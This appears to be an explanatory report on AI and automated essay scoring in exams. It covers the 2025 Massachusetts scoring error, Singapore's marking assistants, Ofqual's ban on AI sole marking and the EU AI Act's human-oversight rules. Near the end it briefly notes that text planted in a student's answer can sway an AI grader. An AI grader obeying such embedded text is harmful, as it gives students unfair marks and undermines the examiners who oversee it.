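In some American state tests, a machine gives most essays their only score, whereas the AI marks in the Olympiad study had no effect on who joined the Indian team. The machine is typically an automated scoring engine trained, like the older essay-scoring programs, on essays that people have scored. The Center for Assessment (2026), an American organisation that advises states on testing, reports that language models now supplement these engines for essays, short answers and spoken responses.

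Testing programmes divide grading between machines and people in different ways. The table draws on the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* and Wood, Nam and Li's *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (2026). The New Jersey figure comes from a state spokesperson quoted in the newsletter ClassCloud, a weaker source than the others.

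| Test | Machine's role | Essays that a person also scores |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | First score | A 10% sample, and any the engine cannot score |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | One of the scores | All |
| Texas, spring 2024 | First score | Those the engine is unsure of or cannot score normally |
| New Jersey, before its new adaptive tests | Only score for about 90% | About 10% |
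| ACT writing test | One of two scores | All |

ACT, which runs a college admission test, introduced its engine in October 2022 for students outside the United States and had extended it to its national digital test by December 2023. If the engine failed on an ACT essay, that essay would also have a human score that could reveal the error. In Texas, a person sees a failure only if the engine also reports low confidence. The ETH researchers tried the same kind of rule on the thermodynamics exam.

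Most of what is known about accuracy in real use comes from the organisations that run the tests. The Texas study found that every question met all the performance criteria on a random sample. The engine did poorly on the answers it had sent to people, and the study takes this as a sign that the engine's confidence measure picks out the hard ones. That is reasonable, although human scorers may also disagree more on those answers. New Jersey's testing contractor, Cambium, expects about a quarter of responses on the new tests to go to people, which would be more than before if the earlier figure counts the same thing.

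### The 2025 error in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tests pupils every year with the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). People scored all its open-ended answers until the state began to study automated essay scoring in 2018. The state was interested because automated scoring could get results to pupils, parents and schools sooner, according to a memo from Massachusetts DESE (2019).

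In 2025 the automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays (0.2%), according to the state's account in Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Each summer the department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

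After the district's report reached the state, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also had the score distributions of randomly selected batches rechecked. It says the problem was resolved in early August, but described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue", which does not explain why an engine would give zero to an essay worth six points.

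The department said the errors affected 145 districts, with an average of one or two students in each. That average is inconsistent with the total of 1,400 essays, which works out to nearly ten per district.

In its statement, the department called the system AI but did not say what kind. The system scores essays based on examples scored by people, and the state was studying automated scoring before general language models could do the job. This suggests an older type of engine, though a company can also train a language model on scored essays. The case is therefore poor evidence about graders like GPT-6 Astra or Gemini, but better evidence about how a testing system discovers that its automated scoring has failed.

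A person also scores 10% of the essays, as a check on the machine. If that sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the wrongly scored essays, yet it was a teacher who raised the alarm. One possible reason is that the check looked at overall agreement. Suppose the fault cost each affected essay three points on average. Over the 75,000 essays in the sample, the machine's average score would fall by

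$$\frac{140 \times 3}{75{,}000} \approx 0.006 \text{ points},$$

which nobody would notice. Someone who looked at every essay with a gap of several points between the two scores would probably have found the fault, provided that the human scores were ready in time.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that a 90–10 split between machine and human scoring may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. For a fault of this size, investigating the large gaps would probably help more than a bigger sample. Sample size matters more for small faults. If a fault affects only ten essays, a random 10% sample will miss all of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

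The teacher's report was a useful safeguard, but such reports mainly catch scores that are too low. A teacher who knows that a pupil writes well will question a zero, but is much less likely to complain about an undeserved six. The applicants at UCLouvain behaved the same way when they reviewed their scripts.

The count of 1,400 also includes only essays that the technical fault affected, not those that the engine misjudged while working normally, so one in 536 is not the engine's error rate.

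### Marking assistants in Singapore

Singapore's education ministry has introduced AI to schools mainly as a source of feedback. The Straits Times (2024) described five tools that the ministry had been bringing in since June 2023. Three were marking systems that act as "learning feedback assistants", and students and teachers used them.

Mark.ly is a marking assistant that leaves teachers in charge of the marking. The project page from GovTech, the government's technology agency, lists it as shortlisted for an incubator. According to the page, teachers spend much of their time on marking, struggle to grade consistently and return feedback late. Mark.ly is meant to make marking faster and more consistent and to give teachers data about their students' work.

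There appear to be no public figures on how closely Mark.ly's marks match teachers' marks. Evidence that the tool is consistent would not show this. A useful test would have teachers mark a sample of scripts before they see the tool's suggestions, because a teacher who sees a suggested mark first may stay close to it.

### England's rule that a person must mark

Ofqual regulates GCSEs, A levels, vocational qualifications and apprenticeship assessments in England. It does not regulate university degrees, so its rules do not cover the British university essays discussed earlier. In September 2023 it wrote to all the exam boards and other awarding organisations to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained in a policy paper that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency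 in how AI awards marks could make results unfair.

The first reason is that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of ...", according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications. An AI cannot meet that definition however accurate it is, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before one could mark alone. Better test results could address only the second reason. According to the notice, the ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

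Ofqual does not count software as AI if it can only apply a marking grid written by human experts, so the ban does not cover it.

The position is the same at the end of 2026. Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that in July Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said AI is worse at marking than enthusiasts claim, because it makes mistakes, hallucinates and reflects biases. He also said that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system.

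Ofqual wants exam boards to explore using AI to check human markers and to train them. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls these uses promising but says AI is far from ready to take over high-stakes marking. The UCLouvain audit, in which Gemini's marks revealed scripts where a grader had clicked the wrong button, is the kind of check Ofqual has in mind.

#### How much human marking is enough

A ban on sole marking leaves open how much a person has to do. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, says that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules, and that the amount of human involvement needed for accountability is still a key question for the regulator. If AI were ever the primary marker, Williamson sees three possible arrangements:

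- People mark every answer a second time, which saves little or no work.
- People mark a subset of the answers again.
- People only monitor the statistics of the AI's marks.

The Massachusetts error shows a risk of the third arrangement, since hundreds of badly wrong scores can change the average by only a few thousandths of a point. The Massachusetts system would not be allowed for a GCSE, because a human scores only one essay in ten and the machine is the sole marker of the rest.

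On the thermodynamics exam, a confidence rule kept 62.8% of GPT-6 Astra's judgements and flagged the rest for a person. If an A level were marked this way, a student's total would include some human judgement, but the AI alone would decide most of it. That would make the AI at least the primary marker, so the scheme would probably fail Ofqual's test.

Williamson also argues that close agreement with human marks does not prove that a marking system is valid. An exam board needs evidence that the marks reflect the skills the exam is meant to test, and it needs more evidence when AI has more influence on the result. How easily the board can collect this evidence depends on the type of system. Experts can fully interpret an older engine built on chosen features, and it always gives the same mark to the same answer. They cannot fully trace how a general language model produced a mark, and the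 mark may change between runs. However, a general model that has not been trained on marked scripts does not learn the biases of past examiners, although it may have learned other biases from its training text.

An interpretable system can still grade poorly, as some older engines did by openly rewarding length. The argument for transparency is stronger for appeals, because students in England can ask for a review of a mark, and the reviewer needs to know why the marker gave it. Language models can write a fluent justification for a wrong mark, so their explanations may not help. City & Guilds' *Assessment marking using AI with confidence*, a guide for colleges that mark their own students' work, recommends telling learners who is reviewing their work and how much of the reviewing the AI does.

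The working paper does not compare the accuracy of particular models, and it appeared before GPT-6 Astra's thermodynamics results. The later studies still fit its conclusion that there is evidence for AI marking on particular exams but no general case for it. Agreement was close on mathematics and thermodynamics but much weaker on the Manchester psychology essays.

Text inside a student's answer can also sway an AI grader, as *CHiLLER* (2026) found for one version of its grader. Williamson lists gaming among the risks that exam boards would have to monitor.

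### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra legal duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes and systems meant to decide who is admitted. An AI that set the marks in UCLouvain's entrance exam would probably fall into both groups.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI tool in a school is high-risk. The Act has exceptions for tools that pose little risk because they do not materially influence a decision. Its preamble gives the example of a system that checks a teacher's finished grades and flags those that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. An AI second reader that only points examiners to scripts worth rechecking might qualify for the same reason. A grader that proposes the mark before the teacher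 has decided would have a much weaker claim to an exception.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be aware that they may trust the system too readily. The school or university using the system must assign this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

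These duties do not require a person to mark every script. A European university could in principle let an AI grade most of an exam if competent staff supervised it and could overrule it. Ofqual's rule would forbid this for an A level. The Act mentions over-reliance, presumably because the power to overrule an AI means little if a lecturer approves 400 of its marks in an afternoon.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the same date. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain both the developer's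 and the university's oversight duties. Until then, a university in the EU that grades exams with AI has to follow data protection law and its own exam regulations, but not the Act's rules on human oversight.
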